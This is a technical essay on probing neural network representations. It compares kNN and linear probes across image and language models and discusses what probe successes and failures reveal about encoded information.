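GeoSelect, the paper's own method, favors images that differ from one another and also have varied content. It ranks first with kNN and fourth with a linear probe. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.1, but the linear scores span only 0.6 points, and the paper advises caution about small differences because limited resources allowed only a few independent training runs. The linear scores are better read as showing no clear difference between the methods than as contradicting the kNN ranking.

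The probes can disagree more on individual tasks. On EuroSAT, where the task is to identify the type of land in an image, the network trained on the random 1% scores 3.6 points lower than the full-archive network with kNN but 0.6 points higher with a linear probe.

The two probes also rank models in opposite orders on radar images. In one comparison, 1% of a radar archive was selected by looking at ordinary satellite images of the same places. Using this subset instead of the whole archive raises the linear score on a land-cover task by 0.7 points but lowers the kNN score by 0.5. Selecting the images by their radar content improves both scores.

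### Unusable features or too few labels?

Two rankings may disagree because of the number of labels rather than the type of probe. In Ericsson and colleagues' results on aircraft photographs, BYOL scored 53.9% with a linear probe and plenty of labels, while a network trained with labels on ImageNet scored 43.6%. The order reversed in a test that used five aircraft classes at a time, with 20 labelled images of each, and assigned each new image to the class with the nearest mean. There, BYOL scored 62.7% and the supervised network scored 68.9%. Both the classifier and the amount of labelled data had changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to either one alone.

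Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, offer a way to separate such causes. They divide a probe's error into four parts:

- approximation error, which would remain even with the best possible weights for the network and the probe
- usability error, which is added because self-supervised training arranges the features in a way that doesn't suit the probe
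- probe generalization error, which is added because the probe learns from a limited number of labelled examples
- encoder generalization error, which is added because the network learned from a limited number of images

They estimated these parts for 169 self-supervised vision models on ImageNet.

Usability error and probe generalization error can favor different networks. Suppose network A has a usability error of 15 points and network B has one of 20, and they are equal in approximation and encoder generalization. If the probe generalization error with few labels is 10 points for A and 3 for B, B ranks first, with a combined error of 23 points against A's 25. With many labels and the same features, the probe generalization errors might shrink to 2 and 1, which would put A first, with 17 points against B's 21.

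A linear probe's training error on a very large labelled set roughly estimates its usability error, and the extra error on new examples indicates how well it generalizes. Training error isn't informative for kNN, but one can leave each query out of the bank and repeat the test with banks of different sizes. If the gap between two networks closes as the bank grows, the weaker one mainly needed more labels.

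Even when every model is tested with a linear probe, the ranking can change with the number of labels and the models' starting weights. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2024) trained networks with eight self-supervised methods on eleven medical image datasets and tested them with linear classifiers. Among ResNet-50s that started from ImageNet weights, DINO did best on average when labels were scarce, but BYOL was slightly ahead with all the labels. Among those that started from random weights, MoCo v3 was ahead in most cases, though NNCLR narrowly beat it with 1% of the labels.

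Some features need far more labels than others. On one set of abdominal scans, cutting the labels to 1% lowered accuracy by 24 points for DINO's ResNet-50 but by only 11 for SimCLR's, with both networks starting from random weights. But on chest X-rays, DINO's accuracy was 2.9 points higher with 1% of the labels than with all of them. More labels shouldn't normally hurt a well-trained probe, so chance or the way Bundele and colleagues trained the classifiers may also have affected some of these comparisons.

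### What each protocol costs

Marks and colleagues estimated how many GPU-hours each protocol takes on ImageNet for one model:

| Protocol | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| kNN probe | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 1% of labels | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% of labels | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Linear probe | 36 | 70 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 94 | 184 |

By these figures, kNN takes 50 to 60 times less compute than a linear probe and ranks the models in nearly the same overall order, so it is a good choice for tracking a network during training or for a first comparison of many models.

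But the comparison somewhat overstates how much more computation the linear probe needs. Its 100 passes require a lot of computation mainly if every image goes through the network again in each pass. Storing the representations once, as Alain and Bengio did, would bring the total much closer to that of kNN, although the probe could then no longer train on freshly cropped and flipped images. The kNN figure also leaves out the search for neighbors. For a ResNet-50, comparing 50,000 validation images with 1.28 million stored vectors takes about 130 trillion multiplications. A modern GPU can do this in under a minute at full speed, but a CPU takes longer.

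Tuning adds computation for both probes. *Less Is More* tries 50 combinations of ten learning rates and five weight penalties for each linear probe on a classification task. For kNN, it tries five values of k and two distances. A single search for the 20 nearest neighbors under each distance is enough to test all five values of k.

### What a ranking needs to report

Published kNN rankings can differ even when they use the same k. Barlow Twins is 0.3 points ahead of SwAV in DINO's table and 1.4 points behind it in Marks and colleagues' results with raw features. Both studies used k = 20, but DINO's table uses votes weighted by cosine similarity, while Marks and colleagues used Euclidean distance. The downloaded Barlow Twins weights may also have differed, so the choice of distance isn't necessarily the cause.

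To make a ranking reproducible, researchers need to state:

- which weights they used, and which layer and vector they probed (for example, the class token or the average patch vector)
- whether they normalized the features, how, and from which data they took the means and variances
- every setting of the probe, such as k or the weight penalty, along with the size of the kNN bank and any cropping or flipping of the linear probe's training images
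- which labelled data they used to choose these settings, and whether they chose them separately for each model

Whether probe settings are fixed or tuned separately affects what a ranking means. Marks and colleagues fixed the settings in advance, so they tested every model in the same way, but a learning rate that suits DINO's features can fail badly on SimSiam's unless the probe normalizes the features first. *Less Is More* tunes both probes on validation data for each model and dataset, which brings each score closer to the best the probe can do with that representation. However, two models' kNN scores may then come from different distance measures or different vectors. If the order of two models changes between fixed and tuned settings, that order depends on the probe's setup as well as on the features.

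## What does each probe find in the hidden layers of real networks?

In *Deep Contextualized Word Representations*, which introduced the language model ELMo, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier to read parts of speech from the hidden vectors. They read word senses, such as whether "play" refers to sport or to theater, by finding the nearest stored vector. They scored the word-sense predictions by F1, which combines the share of correct answers found with the share of given answers that are correct.

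| ELMo layer | Parts of speech, linear probe (accuracy) | Word senses, nearest neighbor (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97.3% | 67.4 |
| Second | 96.8% | 69.0 |

"Deep contextualized word representations" concluded that ELMo's first layer is better for syntax and its second layer is better for meaning. But it tested syntax with a linear probe and meaning with a nearest-neighbor probe, so the second layer may have done better on meaning because its nearest neighbors are more useful, rather than because it holds more information about meaning. CoVe, an older model taken from a translation system, showed the same pattern, but each task was again tested with only one probe. Separating the two explanations would require running both probes on both tasks.

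Both probes are linear in form, though, and differ only in how they get their weights. Peters and colleagues averaged the training vectors for each sense and chose the sense with the nearest average. As with collapsed classes, this nearest-mean rule has flat boundaries, whether it uses Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. A trained classifier can ignore a noisy coordinate, while a nearest-mean rule uses every coordinate at the scale it has in the network.

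Part of the layer difference would probably remain under any probe, because word identity helps with tagging parts of speech but not with choosing between senses of the same word. Knowing the word is enough to get most parts of speech right, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from ELMo's first layer. The differences are also small. Always choosing the sense that the dictionary WordNet lists first scores 65.9, only 1.5 points below ELMo's first layer.

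### Identifying a sentence's language

A cleaner comparison runs both probes on the same layers for the same task. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, did this for language identification, using FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into 204 languages. They probed two networks of about the same size. LaBSE is a sentence encoder trained to give translations similar vectors, while Qwen2.5-0.5B is an ordinary language model with no such objective. In both cases they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. These are the F1 scores:

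| Network | Layer | Linear probe | kNN probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | First | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| LaBSE | Middle | 94.2 | 78.9 |
| LaBSE | Last | 70.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | First | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Middle | 91.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Last | 92.5 | 71.7 |

The two probes rank the layers in the same order but measure very different gaps between them. Qwen's middle layer scores almost as well as its first with the linear probe, but 28 points lower with kNN. On LaBSE's last layer, the linear probe still works fairly well while kNN is almost useless, which is the opposite of the effect of linear concept erasure.

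FLORES-200 has separate sentences for training (997 per language) and testing (1,012). If the bank came from the training sentences, as the setup implies, it contained no translations of the test sentences, so the nearest-neighbor probe's errors can't come simply from matching a sentence to its own translations, which have the wrong language label.

The bank held 200 sentences in each of the 204 languages, or 40,800 vectors, and the probe took a majority vote among the 256 nearest. A modified version of the explanation still works if the 200 sentences are the same in every language and the vectors encode only meaning. Each sentence then forms a tight group of 204 translations. The 256 nearest neighbors of a test sentence are the group closest to it in meaning, plus 52 vectors from the next group. Every language gets one vote and 52 of them get a second, so the probe has to choose among those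 52 and is right about once in 204 times.

Lopo and colleagues report correlations that fit this account. They measured how similar each language's sentences were to their translations. The more similar they were, the worse kNN was at identifying the language, with a correlation of −0.71 in LaBSE's last layer and −0.43 in Qwen's middle layer.

### Was k too large?

Setting k = 256 may have lowered kNN's scores unnecessarily. The bank has only 200 vectors per language, so at least 56 of the votes are always wrong, even if every language forms a perfect cluster. These wrong votes do little harm when they are scattered, as the first-layer scores show, but they matter much more when sentences group by meaning.

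Suppose each vector is the sum of a meaning part and a small language part, and the two lie in separate directions. The query's nearest neighbors are then the translations of the bank sentence closest to it in meaning, and the translation in the query's own language is slightly closer than the rest. A nearest-neighbor probe with k = 1 picks that translation and is always right. With k = 256, the vote also includes all the other translations of that sentence and the 52 closest translations of the next closest sentence. The query's language always gets two votes, but so do 51 others, so a random choice among the tied languages is right only about once in 52 times. A linear probe is always right because it can ignore the meaning part.

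Real translations also differ in ways unrelated to language, so k = 1 would not score perfectly on LaBSE. But it could score well above 3.9, and this would be easy to test. Until someone does, the low score shows only that sentences in LaBSE's last layer don't form large clusters by language. The closest few neighbors may still have the right language.

The two probes also used different amounts of data. If the linear probe was trained on the whole training split, it used about 203,000 labelled sentences, five times as many as the kNN bank held.

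Lopo and colleagues also ran the probes on NTREX-128 (news in 128 languages) and NusaX (12 languages, mostly from Indonesia), where the gaps between the probes are harder to interpret. On NusaX, LaBSE's last layer scored 65.4 with a linear probe and 0.0 with kNN. The linear probe was trained on NusaX itself, but the kNN bank still came from FLORES-200, so only kNN was tested on a different type of text from its bank. Random guessing among 12 languages would score above zero, so the voting rule probably contributed to the kNN score.

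### The class token and the average

LaBSE's training compares translations using a single vector, the class token. When the probes read this vector in the last layer instead of the average of the token vectors, the linear score falls from 70.9 to 30.0, while the kNN score rises from 3.9 to 7.7. Much of what the linear probe reads from the average must therefore come from the vectors of individual tokens, which the training doesn't compare directly and which can retain traces of the script and vocabulary.

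Lopo and colleagues argue that kNN may reflect the geometry more directly, and that linear probes can hide the loss of language information between layers. The first claim is fair, but the second depends on what "loss" means. If an accurate linear probe can still recover the language, the information is still there, but its contribution to distance has changed.

They also fitted a linear discriminant analysis, which could help test this. It finds directions in which the class means differ a lot compared with the variation within classes. On Qwen's middle layer, a linear classifier using 100 of these directions identified the language with about 91% accuracy. If kNN also did well on the coordinates along those 100 directions, each scaled by its variation within languages, the raw distances would be the main reason for kNN's score of 55.3.

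### A few coordinates can decide what counts as near

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that in many language models a few coordinates, often just one to three, dominate both the cosine similarity and the Euclidean distance between hidden vectors. These "rogue dimensions" were not the ones that mattered most to the models' behavior. Standardizing the coordinates largely corrected the problem.

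For example, suppose every vector has a 10 in one coordinate, and the other coordinates together have length 1. If the cosine similarity of those other coordinates is c, the similarity of the full vectors is

$$\frac{100 + c}{101}$$

Two neighbors with c = 0.8 and c = 0.2 then have full similarities of 0.998 and 0.992. They are still in the right order, but in a weighted vote at τ = 0.07 the closer one counts only 9% more than the other. Without the large coordinate, it would count about 5,300 times as much.

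With Euclidean distance, the order of the neighbors can also change. If the large coordinate is either 9 or 11, a neighbor with c = 0.8 but the other value is at a squared distance of 4.4, while one with c = 0.2 and the same value is at 1.6, so the worse match ranks first.

Massive activations are very large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in the middle layers of ten language models, these values put between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance along a single direction. That direction accounts for the same share of the mean squared distance between two randomly chosen vectors, since the mean squared distance is twice the total variance.

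They studied sparse autoencoders, but their main warning also applies to kNN. One of their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A kNN distance that mostly measures one direction can be just as uninformative about the others.

Whether this affects a kNN probe depends on which tokens it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur mainly at the first position in the text. Leaving that position out lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, so a probe on the last token should hardly be affected. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share only falls to 99.7%.

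Averaging over tokens can spread the effect to the whole sentence. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero there, the average is about 50 for a sentence of 20 tokens and 25 for one of 40. A sentence's nearest neighbors by Euclidean distance would then mostly be sentences of similar length. This could help or hurt language identification, because the number of tokens depends on both the language and what the sentence says.

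Delisle and Tan did not test Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model in the language experiment, among their ten, but it may have the same problem. Lopo and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.92 between translations in its middle layer, compared with 0.75 in LaBSE's last layer. Yet kNN scores 55.3 on Qwen and 3.9 on LaBSE, the reverse of what we would expect if higher similarity meant that a network ignored language more. Much of Qwen's similarity may therefore come from a large component that all sentences share, including unrelated ones. Measuring the similarity of unrelated sentences would settle this.

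Local dimension may also contribute to the dip in the middle layer, since close neighbors are harder to find when there are more independent directions of variation. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) estimated this dimension around individual text excerpts in three language models, including Qwen2.5-7B. On average, it rose from the early layer to the intermediate one, then fell or levelled off. They did not run either probe, so how much local dimension affects kNN accuracy is an open question.

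### 113 yes-or-no questions

The language experiment covers one property, while *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests probes on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The labels record, for example, whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether an athlete played basketball, or whether a sentence was grammatical. The probes read the last token's vector in the language model Gemma-2-9B, mostly at layer 20 of 42, where they worked best.

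Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether probes on the features of sparse autoencoders beat ordinary ones, which on average they didn't. The ordinary probes were of five types:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the top principal components
- kNN
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a network with one to three hidden layers

Each probe was trained on up to 1,024 examples, and its setting was chosen from ten options using validation data. Logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC.

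This is a good result for linear probes because they had few training examples. Gemma-2-9B's vectors have 3,584 coordinates, so a hyperplane can fit any labelling of 1,024 examples in general position. The linear probe still generalized best on more datasets than any rival did, presumably with help from the penalty.

The result is less informative for kNN. A count of wins doesn't show how far behind kNN was on a typical dataset, and two features of the test may have hurt its performance. First, the ten settings were ten values of k, up to 100, with no search over distances or rescaling. Second, Gemma-2-9B's dominant direction accounts for 70% of the variance when all tokens are counted, even though it is the weakest among the ten models above.

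AUC also puts kNN with small k at a disadvantage. It measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, and an unweighted vote with k = 5 can give only six different scores. Many examples therefore tie, and each tie between a positive and a negative example counts as only half a correct ranking. A linear probe gives nearly every example its own score. Weighting the kNN votes by distance would break most of the ties.

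The datasets also contain shortcuts that would probably help both probes. In a task to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. When they ran the logistic probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Vectors for the same final token also tend to lie close together, so a kNN probe could easily have learned the same shortcut, and agreement between the two probes would not have revealed the mistake.

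Some datasets also contain wrong labels, so a higher score doesn't always mean that a probe reads the property better. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three large language models to judge 1,000 examples from the dataset on grammatical sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25% of them. Some sentences labeled grammatical were plainly ungrammatical, and the logistic probe had marked them as ungrammatical.

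### System prompts and the similarity of token patterns

Other researchers have compared linear probes with measures of geometry that are not kNN but respond to some of the same things. One of these is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. Let X and Y be two tables of vectors for the same tokens, one token per row, with the mean of each column subtracted. Then

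$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one table is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other. These are also the changes that leave Euclidean neighbors in the same order.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA to measure how system prompts (the instructions placed before a user's question) change a language model's hidden vectors. They wrote 20 system prompts in five categories, including personas, output formats and safety rules, and combined them with 100 questions. They also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the prompt's category.

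Across the 14 models, the probe's accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, with chance at 21%. CKA between the vectors with and without a prompt ranged from 0.88 to 1.0 across layers, and for safety prompts it stayed near 1 almost everywhere. A linear probe could therefore read the category even where the pattern of similarities between tokens had hardly changed.

A simple example makes this less surprising. Suppose a prompt adds the same small vector to every token's hidden vector. Subtracting the column means removes the added vector, so the CKA between the hidden vectors with and without the prompt is exactly 1. The probe reads the difference between those two sets of vectors, which here is the added vector itself and contains no information about the question.

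A kNN probe on the ordinary vectors would have a much harder task, for the same reason as in the language experiment. Each question appears under 19 of the prompts in the probing data. If the question determines most of the vector, the nearest neighbors are the vectors for the same question under the other 18 prompts. For a prompt in a category of four, 15 of those 18 belong to the wrong category. kNN might well succeed on the difference vectors.

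The high linear accuracy also needs checking, because with only 19 prompts in five categories, a probe could learn to recognize each prompt rather than what the prompts in a category have in common. Unless the cross-validation kept all of a prompt's vectors in the same fold, the probe was tested only on prompts that were also in its training data.

Massive activations may also explain some of the differences between models. CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. If one direction has 99.9% of the variance and the prompt doesn't change activations along it, CKA stays close to 1 however much the other directions change. The Qwen-2.5 models were among those whose CKA changed least, and Qwen-2.5-7B has the most dominant direction in Delisle and Tan's measurements. Repeating the analysis without that direction would show whether system prompts really affect Qwen less.

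### Density clusters in image networks

Clusters also describe geometry without a kNN vote. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) compared them with linear probes in two image networks trained with labels, ResNet152 and a vision transformer. For 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes, he estimated how densely the vectors were packed around each image's vector, then grouped the images around the density peaks without using the labels. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the groups match the classes. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups.

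Linear probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth in both networks. In ResNet152, the clusters bore no relation to the 300 classes until the last few layers and then changed very quickly. Doimo also measured what share of each image's 30 nearest neighbors belonged to its class, which is closer to kNN but is still not the accuracy of a vote:

| ResNet152 layer | Same-class share of 30 neighbors | ARI of density clusters |
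|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 | 0.83 | 0.6 |

Doimo's explanation is that a linear probe uses labels to divide the data, so it can work even where the density is uniform. Clusters appear only when regions of low density separate the peaks.

A kNN vote should fall in between. At layer 145, on average, six of the 30 neighbors come from the right class. If the other 24 are scattered over the remaining 299 classes, six votes are enough for the right class to win. The vote could therefore be accurate at a layer where the clusters are still almost unrelated to the classes.

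iGPT, an image network trained without labels, is a clearer example of the difference. The same-class share of neighbors reached 0.35 in its middle layers and fell to about zero by the end, while the ARI was close to zero throughout. The middle layers had useful neighbors but no clusters that matched the classes.

Some of the late change in ResNet152 could be due to the vectors Doimo compared. Doimo trained the linear probe on each feature's average over the image, but found neighbors and clusters using the activations at every position. Two photographs of the same kind of dog can therefore be far apart if the dogs are in different parts of the image. The vision transformer avoids this problem because both methods read its class token. Its same-class share rose more gradually, and its clusters began to match the classes around the middle of the network, some blocks before linear accuracy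 levelled off.

### Choosing a layer for new classes

Differences like these matter less if the only aim is to choose a layer. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, looked for the layer that best separates classes a network has never been trained on. They fine-tuned six image networks on 15 classes and tested every stage of each network on five new ones. The new classes were kinds of flower in one experiment and, in the other, calligraphers to be identified from the Chinese characters they had drawn.

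The researchers scored each layer by the accuracy of a linear probe trained on 500 images of the new classes, by the share of an image's nearest neighbors that had its class, and by how well automatic clusters matched the classes. In most cases, the same layer scored best on all three measures. It was an early layer in the standard vision transformer (ViT) and the final layer in Swin, a transformer that merges neighboring patches as it goes deeper. Each network's best layer was usually similar for flowers and calligraphy.

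The measures also agreed fairly well on which networks handled the flowers best. ViT came first and Swin last on both the linear probe (90% and 67%) and the neighbor share (0.36 and 0.24). The measures agreed less on calligraphy, where ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, tied for second on the linear probe (96%) but had the lowest neighbor share of the six networks (0.47). The linear scores for calligraphy ranged only from 93% to 97% on 360 test images, so they hardly distinguished the networks.

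The neighbor shares themselves are hard to trust. Dyballa and colleagues set k to the number of examples in each class, so well-separated classes should give a share close to 1. But on the 15 classes the networks had learned from natural photographs, the share never exceeded 0.20, while linear probes were at least 92% accurate. The most likely explanation is that k was several times larger than the number of images per class in the comparison. This would cap the share at the same value in every layer of a network, so it could leave the choice of layer unchanged while making the shares useless as a measure of how well the classes separate.

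## What can be inferred when a probe succeeds or fails?

To choose a layer, a researcher only needs scores that rank the layers correctly. Most probing studies go further and treat a good score as evidence that a property is present in the vectors, that it is easy to read there, or that the network uses it, though these claims need different evidence.

### Processing cannot add information about a label

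The standard measure of whether a property is present is mutual information. For a label T and a representation R, it is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the label without any other information. H(T | R) is the average number still needed once the vector is known. With two equally common classes, H(T) is 1 bit, so the mutual information lies between 0 and 1 bit.

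A layer's output cannot have more mutual information with the label than its input has. Any rule that predicts the label from the output also works on the input, because one can run the layer first and then apply the rule. If the layer is invertible, any rule for the input also works on the output after one undoes the layer, so the mutual information is the same on both sides.

In ResNet-50, the linear probe's error fell steeply with depth, even though the layers' mutual information with the classes could only fall or stay the same. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion printed as a page of hexadecimal codes. The codes contain everything in the picture, but a person reading them couldn't quickly recognize the lion. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a related problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from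 the retina". A powerful enough classifier might identify objects from the activity of the retina, but that wouldn't mean that the retina recognizes objects.

Pimentel and colleagues take the argument further for language models by assuming that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different sentences or positions. A large enough lookup table could then recover the sentence from any of its vectors, so the vectors carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same reasoning should apply to an untrained network, since random weights are also very unlikely to produce identical vectors for different inputs. Yet the logistic probe of Li and colleagues did far better on a trained GPT-2 than on a randomized one. If both networks preserve the text, mutual information can't explain that difference.

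### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues derive their preference for the most accurate probe from a bound on mutual information. If a probe assigns probabilities q to the labels, its expected cross-entropy is

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid R)\big)\right]$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. H(T) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English parts of speech, the bound shows that BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits.

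On this view, a probe can predict a property from held-out vectors only if those vectors carry information about it, so it makes no sense to ask, as researchers do with control tasks, whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has merely learned the task.

The bound can still be loose. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT but only 0.23 with fastText's fixed word vectors. If BERT's vectors determine the sentence, they also determine the word, so they must carry at least as much information as fastText's. The estimate of BERT's information was therefore at least 0.13 bits too low, apart from chance variation in the test set. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data, but the Turkish training set, at about 38,000 words, was probably too small.

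Pimentel et al. (2020) conclude that a perfect probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about its grammar, which is a fact about the language rather than about BERT. They argue that to learn something about the representation, researchers need a precise definition of how easy the information is to extract.

### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They start from a family V of allowed predictors and ask how much the vectors help the best member of that family:

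$$I_V(R \to T) = H_V(T) - H_V(T \mid R), \qquad H_V(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right]$$

H_V(T) is the lowest loss that a member of the probe family V can reach when predicting T without the vector. V-information is the amount by which using the vector lowers that loss. If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with fixed Gaussian noise, it is the variance of T that a linear regression explains.

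Encryption illustrates the difference between mutual information and usable information. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader without that power, it has almost no usable information about the topic. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, although no processing of a message can increase its mutual information with the topic.

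The four clusters from earlier are a small example of the same effect. The mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information for a linear probe is 0. The usable information rises to 1 bit when a later layer adds the product of the two coordinates.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For families of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from N examples shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Estimates of mutual information for long vectors have no comparable guarantee.

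For a linear probe, V is the set of all softmax classifiers on weighted sums of the coordinates. A penalty or a short training run narrows this set in practice. A kNN probe fits this definition less well because it has no weights to choose once the bank, k and the distance are fixed. Its family is then a single function plus the constant predictions that the definition requires. Tuning k, the temperature and the distance adds perhaps a few dozen more functions.

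The quantity a kNN probe measures depends on the size of its bank of labelled examples. With a large enough bank and a suitable k, the probe measures something close to mutual information. At realistic sizes, its score reflects both how much information is present and how well the chosen distance groups the labels. For a linear probe, by contrast, more labelled data only brings the estimate closer to the same target.

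### Why failure is weak evidence of absence

Belinkov cites studies that took a low probe score to mean that the network doesn't represent the property. This inference is risky for either probe, because a probe can score low even when the vectors completely determine the label. They do so in both the four-cluster example, where a linear probe fails, and the 101-coordinate example, where a kNN probe nearly fails.

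A hidden layer can encode a property even if both probes fail. Suppose the first two coordinates are each +0.5 or −0.5, the label is whether their signs agree, and another 100 coordinates are random noise. A linear probe can do no better than chance. Two vectors with the same label differ in both informative coordinates or in neither, while two with different labels differ in exactly one. Either way, these coordinates add 1 to the squared distance on average. The noise adds an average of 200, so the mean squared distance is 201 whether or not the labels match, and kNN also does hardly better than chance. A multilayer probe with enough training examples could still predict the label perfectly.

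A probe's success is stronger evidence than its failure. If a probe beats the right baseline on held-out data without leakage, the vectors carry information about the labels in that dataset, though the labels may not stand for what the researcher thinks they do.

### What can the next layer read?

Researchers often defend linear probes by pointing to how the network's next layer processes its input. In a transformer, that input is the residual stream, a running sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every earlier layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each layer begins by applying a linear map to this sum. The next layer can therefore pick out anything a linear probe can decode, if it has suitable weights.

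That argument can underestimate what information the next layer can use. A nonlinear step follows the linear map, and four ReLU units are enough to classify the four clusters. A single feed-forward block could therefore use a property that a linear probe misses completely. Ivanova and colleagues make the same point about language models in general, where most transformations between layers are nonlinear.

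A linear probe can overestimate what information reaches the next layer. Most transformers normalize each vector before a layer reads it, which removes differences in overall length. If the vectors for cats and dogs point the same way but those for cats are twice as long, a linear probe on the residual stream separates them perfectly, while the next layer receives the same input for both. Cosine kNN also ignores length, so it can't separate them and is the better guide to the next layer's input in this case. Elhage and colleagues set this normalization aside to simplify the mathematics.

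A linear probe searches every direction for the one that best predicts the label. But the next layer's weights were fixed during training, and a single attention head often reads only 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands.

The corresponding argument for kNN is that transformers also compare vectors. An attention head computes how much one token contributes to another by taking a dot product and applying a softmax. The weighted kNN vote has almost the same form, with the stored vectors as keys, their labels as values, and each neighbor's share of the vote as an attention weight.

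However, attention compares learned projections of the vectors, not the vectors themselves. With learned matrices Q and K, the score between tokens i and j is

$$(Q h_i)\cdot(K h_j) = h_i^\top Q^\top K\, h_j$$

An attention head can therefore ignore the 100 irrelevant coordinates that ruin a kNN vote. A verb can also attend strongly to its subject without the subject attending strongly to the verb, while a distance is the same in both directions. Finally, a head compares tokens within one text, but a kNN probe compares the query with vectors from other inputs, which the network never does.

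Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, tested how much these differences matter. They argue that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component whose input it reads. They trained new Q and K matrices for an attention head to recover a sentence's syntax tree, which records which word depends on which. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attention probe recovered 28.0 of those bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. When they forced Q and K to be equal, which makes the comparison symmetric, the best result in English was 23 bits. Raw dot products, with no learned matrices, would probably recover less, but the researchers didn't test this.

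They then replaced the trained probe with BERT's own attention heads. Although the heads could have extracted most of the tree, no single head produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. Several heads together might still extract it.

Neither probe measures how easy information is to read in general, because that depends on what will read the vectors. A cosine kNN probe is a good match for a search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity, and a linear probe usually suits a new classifier trained on top of a frozen network. For the network's own later layers, a copy of the relevant component is a better probe than either.

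Ivanova and colleagues also suggest reversing the probe by fitting an encoding model, which predicts the vectors from the property, and measuring how much of the vectors' variance it explains. This would help to interpret a gap between the nearest-neighbor and linear probes, because a decodable feature that explains little variance has little influence on the distances between vectors. The hard feature in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues is an example.

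### Removing a direction and fitting the probe again

A probe may find a property in a network's vectors, and even read it easily, without the network relying on that property. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which all of the network's training examples had the same value of a property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the network's vectors.

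A common way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the linear probe's direction from the hidden vectors while the network runs, and see whether the network gets worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this doesn't remove the property. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The network will fail if its later layers use the first coordinate, even though y is still available, but it will be unaffected if they use the second, even though it may depend on y entirely.

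Jiang trained five kinds of small sequence model, with 128 numbers per vector, on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd (parity), the combined result of a series of permutations of three objects, and the current nesting depth of brackets. Four training runs for each combination gave 60 cases. In 58 of them, a new probe fitted after the removal was within two percentage points of the original accuracy. On the bracket task, one model, a transformer, nevertheless lost almost a third of its accuracy after the removal. On the other two tasks, the loss was between 0% and 5%.

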